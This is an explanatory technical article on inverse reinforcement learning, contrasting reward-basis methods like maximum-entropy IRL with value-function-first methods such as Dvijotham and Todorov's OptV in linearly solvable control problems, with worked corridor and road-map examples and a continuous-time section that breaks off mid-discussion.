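# Learning rewards from expert behaviour without repeatedly solving the control problem: value-function bases and reward bases

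## Why learning a reward usually means solving a control problem many times

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function, a numerical description of an agent's goal, from a record of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The inverse problem matters when people do a task well but would struggle to write its goal as a formula, and driving is the usual example. Rudolf Kálmán posed the problem in 1964 as inverse optimal control, economists worked on it as structural estimation, and Stuart Russell introduced the present name in 1998. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) trace this history in their survey, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*.

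Most methods for learning a reward from expert behaviour are slow because they solve a full control problem each time they adjust the reward. They try a reward, solve the control problem to find how an agent with that reward would behave, compare the result with the expert's recorded behaviour, adjust the reward and try again. A smaller family of methods avoids this repetition by first learning how good each situation is for the expert and then calculating the reward from that. This can save a lot of computation, but these methods need a different kind of prior knowledge, and researchers disagree about how hard that knowledge is to obtain.

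### States, rewards and values

When a driver crosses a city to get to work, the *state* s is the road segment the car is on, and the *actions* a are the turns available at the end of it. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. They are simple on a road map, since a left turn leads to the street on the left, but complicated for a helicopter in gusty wind. Each step brings a *reward* r(s, a), which for a commuter would be negative and combine time, fuel and annoyance. Control engineers often flip the sign and call it a *cost*. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

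Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. For a trip with a definite end, γ can be 1, which means no discounting.

The *value function* V(s) is the total future reward that the driver can expect from state s, under a given policy or under the best one. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the same total when the driver takes action a first. For the best policy, the Bellman equation ties the two together:

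Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states the action might lead to. The value of a turn is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the street it leads to. The equation is difficult to solve because V appears on both sides. The value of one street depends on the value of the next, and in a city with loops this chain can lead back to the first street. A solution is a *fixed point*, a set of values that the equation leaves unchanged. The standard way to find it is value iteration, which starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state until the values settle. The *forward problem* is to find the best policy, or its value function, given the reward and the dynamics.

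### A model of experts who make mistakes

Real drivers miss exits. Under the Bellman equation above, an optimal driver never takes an inferior action, so a single wrong turn in the data would rule out every reward under which it was wrong. The most common remedy is the *maximum-entropy model*, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought to this problem. In it, better choices are exponentially more likely than worse ones, and mistakes keep a small but positive probability. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive its now-standard form, the soft Bellman equation:

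Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line has not changed. The second replaces the hard maximum with a smooth one, which exceeds the true maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The third line uses a *softmax* to turn the soft Q-function into action probabilities. If one turn has a Q of −10 and the other a Q of −11, the driver takes the better one about 73% of the time. If the gap is five instead of one, the driver takes the worse turn about 0.7% of the time.

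Like the ordinary equations, these have exactly one bounded solution when γ is below 1, and each sweep of value iteration shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ. Kang (2026) proves both results in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, and also shows that economists had arrived at the same model, with identical choice probabilities, by assuming a perfectly rational agent with random tastes that the researcher cannot see.

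The 2008 paper assigned probabilities to whole paths rather than single actions, making a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This agrees with the soft Bellman equation when the dynamics are deterministic, as on a road map, but can go wrong when they are stochastic. Gleave and Toyer explain that the path formula then lets the modelled agent choose a lucky outcome, subject to a penalty for its improbability, so the agent favours risky shortcuts. The soft Bellman equation avoids this by averaging over each action's possible outcomes before the agent chooses.

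### The inverse problem and two kinds of features

When the reward is unknown, the task is to find one that explains a set of recorded trajectories, given the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor. Usually many rewards explain the trajectories equally well, so every method adds some condition or preference to choose among them.

A separate number for every state and action would be far too much to learn from a few thousand trips. Nearly all methods therefore assume some structure, and the common choice is a *reward basis*: a set of features f₁, f₂, … whose weighted sum represents the reward,

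r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + …

Only the weights θ are unknown. For a road segment, the features might be its length, its speed limit, or whether entering it requires a hard left turn. These are all local facts that anyone can look up on a good map.

The alternative is a *value-function basis*, a set of features whose weighted sum represents V(s). These features have to account for everything that follows from a state. Straight-line distance to the destination is a reasonable feature unless there is a river with only one bridge in between, since the actual route can then be much longer.

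### One pass of the learning loop

The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues uses a reward basis. As a toy example, suppose a driver has two routes to work. The direct route takes 10 minutes and has four turns, and the ring road takes 12 minutes and has one. The driver took the ring road on 70% of the logged mornings, so the observed averages are 11.4 minutes and 1.9 turns per trip.

The learner starts with a guess at the weights, say −1 for each minute and 0 for each turn, and solves the forward problem for that guess. The routes have total rewards of −10 and −12, so the direct one is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, and the model predicts it on 88% of mornings, with averages of 10.2 minutes and 3.6 turns. The real driver spends about 1.2 minutes more than predicted and makes about 1.7 fewer turns. These differences, observed feature counts minus expected ones, are the gradient of the log-likelihood.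 A small step in that direction makes the log more probable. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on minutes goes from −1 to −0.88 and the weight on turns from 0 to −0.17.

That completes one pass. Solving the forward problem again with the new weights lowers the predicted share of the direct route to 78%. The share in the log is 30%, so many more passes are needed. The process stops when the expected counts match the observed ones. Ziebart and colleagues note that the problem is convex for deterministic dynamics, so the search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

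The number of paths through a city grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm can't list them all as a person could with two routes. Instead, it makes two passes over the map. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from there to the destination. The logarithm of that sum is the soft value function, and the ratios between the sums give the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the driver's starting position and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment. Multiplying these visits by each segment's features and adding up the results gives the expected feature counts.

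Ziebart and colleagues tested this method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, with 22 features and a map of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The gain is modest, and they simplified the problem to get it. They compared each demonstrated path with a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of all possible ones, partly because this ran much faster.

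### Where the time goes

The forward solve takes nearly all the computing time, while comparing the counts and adjusting 22 weights takes almost none. This repeated solving is called the *inner loop* because it happens inside the loop over candidate rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) and *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) reach the same conclusion about the field as a whole. The Google Maps paper notes that, with a few notable exceptions, these algorithms solve a reinforcement-learning problem at every gradient step.

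According to Kang, the computation in one sweep of soft value iteration is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, and the number of sweeps grows as log(1/ε)/(1 − γ), where ε is the tolerated error. With γ = 0.99, cutting the initial error a thousandfold can take nearly 700 sweeps. The Pittsburgh map has about 900,000 transitions between segments. A discounted problem of that size would need some 600 million updates for one candidate reward, and about 60 billion for a hundred candidates. Road maps multiply the work further because each destination makes a slightly different control problem. Some networks are also much larger, such as the one Barnes and colleagues worked with, which had 200 million states.

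Control problems are harder to solve for physical systems than for road networks, which have a finite number of segments. A robot arm's joint angles and velocities vary continuously, so value iteration needs a grid laid over them. A grid with k points along each of d dimensions has k^d cells. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, tested a simulated arm in which every link adds two dimensions, an angle and a velocity. At a coarse 20 points per dimension, a two-link arm has 160,000 cells, a three-link arm 64 million and a four-link arm over 25 billion. The torques need a grid as well. In their experiments, the grid version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning became intractable beyond two links. A faster computer helps very little, because each new link multiplies the number of cells by 400.

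Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, thought the inner loop was unlikely ever to scale to interesting physical systems. They cited the work of Pieter Abbeel and colleagues on aerobatic helicopters. By their account, Abbeel's group tried inverse reinforcement learning, gave up and recorded reference flights from human pilots instead. Arora and Doshi present the same project as an early success, with preferences over 24 features learned from an expert's flights. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the helicopter project is weak evidence for either side, much weaker than the arithmetic of the grid.

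### Iteration one way, subtraction the other

Methods that avoid repeatedly solving the control problem start from an asymmetry in the Bellman equation, which a three-state example illustrates. The states lie in a row, A → B → C. Each move earns a reward of −1, the episode ends at C, and there is no discounting. A and B each allow only one move, so the soft and ordinary Bellman equations agree.

To get from the rewards to the values, start with zeros and apply the equation to all the states at once:

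| Sweep | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The correct values appear after two sweeps, and a third confirms that nothing moves any more. News of the destination travels back one state per sweep, so a chain of a thousand states would need 999 of them. (Somebody who knew the order of the states could start at C and walk backwards in a single pass. Loops and chance generally destroy any such order.)

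Now suppose we know that the values of A, B and C are −2, −1 and 0, but we don't know the rewards. The reward for leaving A is V(A) − V(B) = −2 − (−1) = −1. The reward for leaving B is V(B) − V(C) = −1 − 0 = −1. Neither calculation requires a guess or depends on the other's result.

The general case works the same way. Rearranging the first line of the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

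and V follows from Q through the log-sum-exp. If the reward depends on the state alone, the value function is enough by itself:

r(s) = V(s) − log Σ exp(γ E[V(s′)]), summing over the actions a

Computing values from a reward requires solving a fixed-point equation in which each state's value may depend on every other state's. The reverse is simpler, because a formula gives the reward at each state from the values of that state and its immediate successors. Both computations require information about the dynamics, since both involve an expectation over the next state s′.

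We can't observe an expert's values or rewards, but the values are more directly related to the recorded actions. Applying the softmax to a candidate Q-function gives the probability of every recorded action, so a computer can score the candidate against the record and improve it without solving the control problem. With a candidate reward, the computer must solve the control problem before it can calculate those probabilities. The search over Q-functions also needs no consistency constraint, because any bounded Q-function is the exact solution for some reward, which can be calculated from the rearranged Bellman equation.

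Control theorists had used this asymmetry for decades without any data. According to Dvijotham and Todorov, these theorists designed a plausible value function by hand and then derived the cost for which it was optimal. Dvijotham and Todorov instead fitted the value function to an expert's behaviour. Their algorithm, OptV, applies to a class of control problems where the formulas are especially convenient.

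### Speed against reuse

People also want to learn a reward because it can still apply when the situation changes. Russell argues, and Arora and Doshi repeat, that a small change in the environment can make a policy useless while leaving the reward intact. If the council closes a bridge, a driver who dislikes left turns still dislikes them, but the best route changes, and so does the value of every street that used to lead to the bridge.

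A table of rewards for the Pittsburgh road map needs about 900,000 entries, one for each transition, and the same table works for every destination. A table of Q-values needs that many entries for each of the 300,000 possible destinations, or about 270 billion in total. Barnes and colleagues give this scaling as a reason for learning rewards in Google Maps. They can compute the reward of each road segment once, store it, and use a fast graph search to find a route for any request.

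A method that learns values first still produces a reward, so it allows some reuse, but its features are a concern. Levine and Koltun, who kept reward features and reduced computation by considering only the neighbourhood of the expert's path, wrote that good value-function bases "are difficult to construct and are not portable across domains". Osa and colleagues later argued similarly that a value function may be harder than a reward to approximate and to transfer to other dynamics.

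The sentence contains two criticisms, one about portability and one about difficulty of construction, and either could hold without the other. "Minutes on a motorway" means the same in Pittsburgh as in Lyon, whereas a feature tuned to how Pittsburgh's streets lead to its bridges is useless anywhere else. Straight-line distance to the destination does transfer, but it is crude in both cities. Difficulty of construction is more a matter of degree, because it depends on how much a designer already knows about the solution to the control problem, which is what a value function describes.

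## Learning the value function first in linearly solvable problems

OptV relies on a class of control problems that Todorov had defined a few years earlier in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. An agent ordinarily has to search through its actions for the best one, but Todorov defined the actions and their costs so that a formula replaces the search. This literature uses costs instead of rewards, so v(s) below is the expected future cost from state s under optimal behaviour, and lower is better.

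### Paying to change the odds

In a *linearly solvable problem*, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly instead of picking from a list of actions. Each state has *passive dynamics* p(s′|s), which describe how the system moves without control, as when a pendulum falls or a random walker wanders. The agent may replace them with any distribution π(s′|s) that gives zero probability to every move that has zero probability under p, so it can't jump straight to the goal unless the passive dynamics allow that move.

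Each step then has a cost with two parts:

cost = q(s) + KL(π‖p), with KL(π‖p) = Σ π(s′|s) log[π(s′|s) / p(s′|s)], summing over the next states s′

The state cost q(s) can be any non-negative function. The second part, the control cost, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the agent leaves the passive dynamics unchanged. Todorov likens log(π/p) to a price that the agent sets for each possible next state before moving, and then pays for the state it reaches. The price is positive for states the agent has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The control cost is the average price the agent pays.

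*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that costs 1 when it lands heads and nothing when it lands tails. Left alone, the coin costs 0.5 on average. Ruling out heads has a control cost of ln 2, about 0.69, which is worse than leaving the coin alone. The best choice is to lower the chance of heads to 27%, which brings the total expected cost to 0.38. An optimal agent in such a problem therefore behaves randomly and makes inferior moves at a predictable rate, much like the expert in the maximum-entropy model.

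### Why the Bellman equation becomes linear

With these costs, the Bellman equation is

v(s) = q(s) + min over π of Σ π(s′|s) [log(π(s′|s) / p(s′|s)) + v(s′)]

Todorov's derivation uses the *desirability* z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which is large where the future cost is small. Since v(s′) equals −log z(s′), the bracket becomes log[π / (p·z)]. The sum is then almost a KL divergence between π and p·z, except that p·z does not add up to one. Its total is E_p[z′] = Σ p(s′|s) z(s′), the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing by this total produces a proper distribution and leaves one extra term:

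v(s) = q(s) − log E_p[z′] + min over π of KL(π ‖ p·z / E_p[z′])

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The agent can make them the same, so the minimum is zero and the optimal policy is

π*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / E_p[z′]

In words, the agent multiplies the passive probability of each next state by that state's desirability and rescales the results to add up to one. Exponentiating what remains of the Bellman equation gives

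z(s) = exp(−q(s)) · E_p[z′]

This equation is linear in z. The final cost determines z at a goal state, where z equals 1 if that cost is zero. Solving one system of linear equations gives z everywhere else. Todorov compares this with policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy by solving a linear system and improving that policy. Solving the whole linearly solvable problem takes about as much work as half of one policy-iteration step. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear because z′ is then raised to the power of the discount factor, but the policy formula still holds with z′ raised to the same power.

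Researchers still use this construction. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) traces the idea of penalising a policy's KL divergence from a reference policy back to Todorov's work. *Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning* (2026) uses the desirability transform to interpret a learned motion planner as an optimal controller.

### Reading costs off an expert in a corridor

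Suppose a corridor has two cells, A and B, and a goal G with zero final cost. Under the passive dynamics, a walker in A stays or moves to B with probability 1/2 each, and a walker in B moves to A or G with probability 1/2 each. An expert moves from A to B with probability 2/3 and from B to G with probability 5/6. What is the state cost of each cell?

The passive probabilities are equal in each cell, so the expert's odds are ratios of desirabilities. From A, the expert is twice as likely to go to B as to stay, so z(B) = 2z(A). From B, the expert is five times as likely to go to G as to A, so z(G) = 5z(A). With z(G) = 1, this gives z(A) = 1/5 and z(B) = 2/5.

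Rearranging the linear Bellman equation gives the cost, q(s) = log(E_p[z′] / z(s)):

- At A, the average desirability of the next state is (1/5 + 2/5)/2 = 3/10. Dividing by 1/5 gives 1.5, so q(A) = ln 1.5.
- At B, the average is (1/5 + 1)/2 = 3/5. Dividing by 2/5 gives 1.5 again, so q(B) = ln 1.5.

Both cells cost about 0.41 per step. The expert moves from B to the goal more reliably than from A to B, and this difference comes entirely from the states ahead of each cell, not from a higher cost at B. Computing the desirabilities from the costs would have required solving two equations together, since z(A) and z(B) depend on each other.

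### Fitting the values to a record

Real data contain counts instead of exact probabilities, so OptV fits the value function that makes the recorded moves most probable. Suppose the expert walks the corridor ten times, starting from A, and makes 30 moves: 6 stays in A, 12 moves from A to B, 2 from B to A and 10 from B to G. These counts match the probabilities above exactly.

The policy formula gives the probability of each move. Taking logarithms, flipping the sign and dropping log p, which doesn't depend on the unknowns, leaves the function that Dvijotham and Todorov minimise:

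L(v) = Σ a(s′) v(s′) + Σ b(s) log Σ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′))

Here a(s′) is the number of recorded moves that arrive at s′, and b(s) is the number that leave s. In the corridor, 8 moves arrive at A, 12 at B and 10 at G, while 18 leave A and 12 leave B.

The counts are enough because, apart from p, the policy's numerator depends only on the state the expert reaches and its denominator only on the state the expert leaves, and taking the logarithm separates the two. A million moves on a grid of 1,000 states reduce to 2,000 counts, and OptV doesn't use which departure went with which arrival. It also doesn't require unbroken trajectories or a record of the expert's actions. However, it makes the strong assumption that the expert's preference between two next states, relative to the passive odds, is the same from every state that offers both. If drivers prefer the bridge to the tunnel when they come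 from the north but not when they come from the east, the fit averages the two preferences, and we can't detect this from the counts alone.

L is convex in v, so a search can't get stuck short of the best fit. The first sum in L is linear. Each term in the second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is always convex. Written in terms of z, L loses this property, because −log z is convex but the logarithm of a weighted sum of z's is concave. Dvijotham and Todorov tried minimising over z and found it slower and prone to local minima. (With a separate number for each state, z is only a relabelling of v and can't create new minima at positive values, so flat regions are a likelier cause of the trouble. With features that are linear in z, the local minima can be real.)

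OptV avoids the inner loop because computing the gradient of L only requires predicting one move ahead from the states the expert visited. For each state, the gradient is the number of recorded arrivals minus the number predicted from the current values. If all the values start at zero, the model predicts that the expert follows the passive dynamics. With 18 departures from A and 12 from B, it predicts 15 arrivals at A, 9 at B and 6 at G, whereas the recorded counts are 8, 12 and 10. A downhill step therefore raises the value, or future cost, of A and lowers those of B and G. The fit is complete when the predicted and recorded counts agree. The maximum-entropy algorithm instead needs expected counts over entire trips, which require a forward solve.

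Dvijotham and Todorov minimise L with Newton's method, using exact first and second derivatives. L already appears in Todorov's 2009 paper. Dvijotham and Todorov call OptV the first inverse algorithm that doesn't solve the forward problem, but economists had estimators without an inner loop from 1993, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) recounts.

### What the record has to contain

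OptV can't assign a sensible value to a state that no recorded move reaches. The supplement to Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* tests it with a car on a hill, using a 101-by-101 grid of positions and velocities. Todorov sampled 20 moves from every grid state and still could not infer values for states where none of the moves landed. If a(s′) is zero but some recorded state could have led to s′, L keeps falling as v(s′) rises, so the best fit is an infinite future cost. This would happen to A if the expert always walked straight from A to B to G, because no move would land on A. OptV can therefore estimate how bad a bad state is only if the expert sometimes enters it by mistake.

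Features reduce this problem by tying the values of different states together. OptV can represent v as a weighted sum of given features, v(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …, and L is still convex in the weights because v is linear in them. (Dvijotham and Todorov also adapt the features to the data, at the price of convexity.)

Once the fit is done, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, recover the cost with the formula

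q(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′))

This is the rearranged Bellman equation from the corridor, and it takes one average per state. OptV first fits a value function, and the formula then gives the cost as well. Osa and colleagues describe OptV as estimating a value function instead of a reward, which is accurate only for the fitting step. That step is the same for problems with a goal, average-cost problems and discounted problems, and only the formula for q changes.

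The formula is exact, but it can magnify sampling error. Suppose the expert had stayed in A 4 times over the ten trips instead of 6, with every other count unchanged. The estimated v(A) would remain 1.61, but v(B) would drop from 0.92 to 0.51. The estimated costs would change from 0.41 in both cells to 0.69 in A and zero in B. A state's value adds up costs over many steps, so its own cost q is often small by comparison, and an error that is tolerable in v can be larger than q.

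### Learning the cost directly

Dvijotham and Todorov also derive OptQ, which maximises the same likelihood but treats q as the unknown. The likelihood depends on q only through z, so OptQ has to solve the linear Bellman equation for every candidate q. In the corridor, a first guess might be a cost of ln 2 in both cells. The two equations then give z(A) = 1/11 and z(B) = 3/11, so an agent with these costs would move from A to B 75% of the time and from B to G about 92% of the time. The expert does so 67% and 83% of the time. The guess is too high, so OptQ has to lower it and solve the equations again.

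For problems with a goal, this search is also convex. *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) expands the linear equation into a sum over all paths to the goal. Each path contributes its probability under the passive dynamics times the exponential of minus its total cost, and the logarithm of this sum is convex in the costs. OptQ is therefore no more likely than OptV to get stuck in a local minimum, but each step takes longer. Its second derivatives are so cumbersome that Dvijotham and Todorov approximate them and advise against learning q directly.

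OptV and OptQ give identical results when each state has its own parameter. With features they generally don't, because the formula linking v to q is nonlinear. In the corridor, the cost is 0.41 per step, which a single constant reward feature represents exactly. An obvious value feature is the number of steps to the goal, 2 from A and 1 from B, but it can't represent the true values exactly. Those are 1.61 and 0.92, a ratio of about 1.76 rather than 2, because the expert sometimes hesitates or steps back and because control has a cost of its own. To express the cost in reward features, Dvijotham and Todorov suggest fitting v first, perhaps with a different set of features, and then fitting the reward features to the resulting q by linear regression. This avoids solving the forward problem during fitting, but any error in v carries over into the regression.

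### Maximum-entropy learning as a special case

The work on OptQ also showed which control problem the maximum-entropy algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues inverts. They had derived the algorithm as a way to estimate a probability distribution over paths, and Dvijotham and Todorov point out that nobody had established whether it inverted a control problem or, if so, which one.

The proof starts by using the linear Bellman equation to rewrite the optimal policy as

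π*(s′|s) = exp(−q(s)) p(s′|s) z(s′) / z(s)

To get the probability of a path, multiply these terms along it. Every z in the middle appears once above the line and once below, and cancels. If the total cost includes the final cost at the goal, this leaves

P(path) = p(path) · exp(−total state cost) / z(start)

The path model of Ziebart and colleagues has the same form without the factor p(path). The two models describe the same behaviour when the passive dynamics are uniform over the available moves, so maximum-entropy learning is OptQ with uniform passive dynamics. The backward pass of the maximum-entropy algorithm is essentially an iterative method for computing z, so the algorithm is slower than OptV for the same reason that OptQ is.

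The costs in the two models agree only after an adjustment. A uniform choice between two moves contributes a factor of 1/2 at each step, so longer paths are already less likely before any state cost is applied. The maximum-entropy model lacks this factor, so it needs a higher cost to match. In the corridor, its cost is ln 3 per step, about 1.10, instead of ln 1.5, a difference of ln 2. The 2012 chapter by Dvijotham and Todorov gives the general rule that the difference is the logarithm of the number of available moves. On a road map, junctions have different numbers of exits, so the adjustment varies from place to place. If the cost in one model is a weighted sum of road features, the cost in the other usually isn't, unless the logarithm of the number of exits is itself a feature.

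Dvijotham and Todorov regard uniform passive dynamics as a serious restriction for physical systems, where a good controller exploits gravity and momentum. Under their own framework in the 2012 chapter, anything the controller can bring about must also be possible by chance, and anything possible by chance must be something the controller can bring about. The agent can therefore always make lucky outcomes more likely by exerting more control, which is the behaviour Gleave and Toyer criticised in the path formula for stochastic dynamics. This is reasonable for a robot joint when the motor and the random disturbances push in the same directions, but less reasonable for a driver, who can't make a traffic light more likely to be green.

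### Fitting ordinary problems into the class

Most published control problems have a list of actions instead of free choice over probabilities. Todorov's way round this is to build a linearly solvable problem in which each original action is still available, with the same transition probabilities and the same cost. He calls this an embedding. For each state s and action a, it requires

q(s) + KL(p̃(·|s, a) ‖ p(·|s)) = original cost of a in s

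where p̃ stands for the original transition probabilities, and q and p are unknown. For any one state, the equations are linear in q and log p, and the condition that p adds up to one completes them. A computer can therefore handle each state separately.

Suppose a cell offers two actions, "stay" and "go", each of which works 90% of the time and otherwise has the other's effect. If neither action has a cost of its own, the equations give equal passive probabilities of staying and going. Each action then has a control cost of 0.37, so q is the original state cost minus 0.37. If the cost of "go" is 0.8 higher than that of "stay", the passive probability of staying rises to 73%. The embedding expresses differences in action costs through the passive dynamics.

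The construction uses the original costs, which are unknown in the inverse problem. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore assume that the cost splits into an unknown part that depends on the state and a known part that depends on the action. They also assume that the transition probabilities are known and that the number of actions in each state equals the number of possible next states. The equations then determine p and the difference between the original state cost and q. OptV recovers q, and adding the difference to q gives an estimate of the original state cost.

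The embedded problem's solution only estimates the original's, because embedding gives the agent extra options. In the example with equal action costs, the original agent can aim for "go" at 90% or "stay" at 90%, each at a control cost of 0.37. The embedded agent can also choose a 70% chance of moving on, at a control cost of 0.08. Todorov found that the embedded values were lower for this reason. No theorem limits the gap between the two solutions. Todorov's 2009 paper gives no error bounds, and Dvijotham and Todorov give no guarantee for the inverse version.

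The evidence for the embedding is experimental, and it is good in the forward direction. In a grid world with random costs between 1 and 10, the original and embedded values had an R² of 0.986, so they lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other. In a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear, Todorov found that the embedded policy cost 0.9% more than the best one, while a random policy cost 64% more. He also approximated shortest paths on a map of 190,914 internet routers by assigning a cost of 40 to every step, so that control costs hardly mattered. Dividing the resulting values by 40 and rounding down gave every path length correctly. Such large state costs suit planning better than learning from an expert, because the expert then makes almost no mistakes, and OptV needs mistakes to estimate the values of bad states.

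### The grid-world and pendulum tests

Dvijotham and Todorov tested the inverse version on an ordinary grid world with obstacles. Each action moved the agent to the intended neighbouring cell with probability 0.9, the cost depended only on the state, and the discount factor was 0.5. They compared OptV with three earlier algorithms: those of Ng and Russell (2000) and Abbeel and Ng (2004), and a linear-programming method by Syed and colleagues (2008). All the algorithms received the exact visit frequencies of the optimal policy, as if the record were infinitely long.

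OptV was the fastest at every grid size. OptQ, which is the same as maximum-entropy learning here because the embedded passive dynamics are uniform, gave the same answer as OptV but took about 20 times as long. The cost of OptV's policy was 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40. The methods of Abbeel and Syed recovered the optimal policy exactly, as their theory guarantees with perfect data, but they don't recover a cost function. Ng and Russell's method does, but the values computed from its cost function were quite different from the true values, while OptV's were very similar to them.

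The discount factor of 0.5 is low, so ten sweeps of value iteration cut the error a thousandfold, compared with nearly 700 sweeps at 0.99. The inner loop therefore needed little computation, and OptV's speed advantage could well be larger in tasks with longer horizons. But the low discount factor probably also makes the values easier to approximate well, because a cost ten steps ahead has about a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one, and each value depends mainly on nearby cells.

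The pendulum test used a problem that already belonged to the linearly solvable class. The goal was to bring an inverted pendulum close to vertical at low speed, on a 70-by-70 grid of positions and velocities, with a separate value for each of the 4,900 states. This time the methods received the exact transition probabilities of the optimal policy:

| Method | Average cost of the recovered policy |
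|---|---|
| OptV | 13.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 41.15 |
| Syed and colleagues | 57.21 |

OptV was also faster by orders of magnitude, and its policy matched the optimal one to within one part in a billion. This accuracy is expected in theory because, with exact probabilities from an expert who fits the model, OptV can compute the desirabilities directly from the ratios, as in the corridor example but for more states. The other two methods needed a list of actions, so Dvijotham and Todorov limited running time by using coarse grids, with 70 control levels for Syed's method and only 10 for Abbeel's. Those grids may explain part of the gap in policy cost.

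The pendulum result is good evidence that OptV is fast and correctly derived, but weak evidence about how well it would learn from a person. The version of OptV with a separate value for each state did poorly in a related pendulum task that used 12,000 sampled moves instead of exact probabilities.

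## Value-function bases in continuous time

A table of values works for a road map but not for a pendulum, because no record covers every combination of angle and speed. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore developed OptVA, a continuous version of OptV that represents the value function as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps. It first places the bumps where the expert's data cluster, then adjusts their positions, shapes and weights. From the 12,000 pendulum moves that were too few for a table, OptVA recovered the value function quite accurately with ten bumps.

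OptVA still uses discrete time steps. In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation, and we get the cost from the value function by differentiating instead of subtracting.

### Costs from derivatives

Take an agent whose position X follows a *diffusion*, a path with a steady push and continual random shocks:

dX = u dt + σ dW

Here u is the agent's control, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. In a short time h, the agent moves by uh plus a Gaussian shock with variance σ²h in each direction. The cost per unit of time is Φ(t, x) + ½|u|², where Φ is the unknown *running cost* of being at x and the second term is the cost of effort. The Bellman equation over the interval h is

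v(t, x) = min over u of { [Φ + ½|u|²] h + E[v(t + h, X at time t + h)] }

For small h, the expected value at the end of the interval is approximately v + h[∂v/∂t + u·∇v + (σ²/2)Δv]. The gradient ∇v points in the direction in which the future cost rises fastest. The Laplacian Δv, the sum of the second derivatives, appears because the shocks move the agent to both sides of x. Where v curves upwards, the average of v over the two sides is higher than v(x).

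The v on each side cancels. The best control is u = −∇v, straight down the slope of future cost, and substituting it gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation*:

Φ = −∂v/∂t − (σ²/2)Δv + ½|∇v|²

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the equation as a balance between the running cost and the rate at which motion changes the remaining cost. In the forward problem, we know Φ but not v, so we have to solve a nonlinear partial differential equation backwards from the final time. If we know v instead, we only have to evaluate the derivatives on the right-hand side at each point.

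When control theorists derived costs from hand-designed value functions, they started from *control-Lyapunov functions*, which are zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and which some control can always make decrease. That property ensures stability, which Kálmán's 1964 work also addressed. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses the same idea to build test problems with known answers by choosing a value function and then constructing dynamics and a cost to match.

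If the expert's controls are recorded, the HJB equation can also be fitted directly. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data* (2020) considers systems without noise and uses separate features for the value function and the state cost. At the expert's recorded control, the HJB equation is jointly linear in all the weights, so each observation gives a linear equation. Setting every weight to zero satisfies all of these equations, as does multiplying a correct solution by any constant. *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore fixes one cost weight in advance. In the diffusion above, the ½ in front of |u|² is the fixed weight.

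### The suboptimality gap

Yumiharu Nakano's recent estimator needs only positions. Nakano (2026), in *An inverse-stochastic-control Galerkin estimator for drift potentials*, assumes that the observed motion follows

dX = ∇U dt + σ dW

The function U is a *potential*, and its gradient ∇U is the agent's average motion, or *drift*. If the agent is optimal, its drift is also −∇v, where v is the value function. Then v = −U up to a function of time alone, so recovering U also recovers v up to that function.

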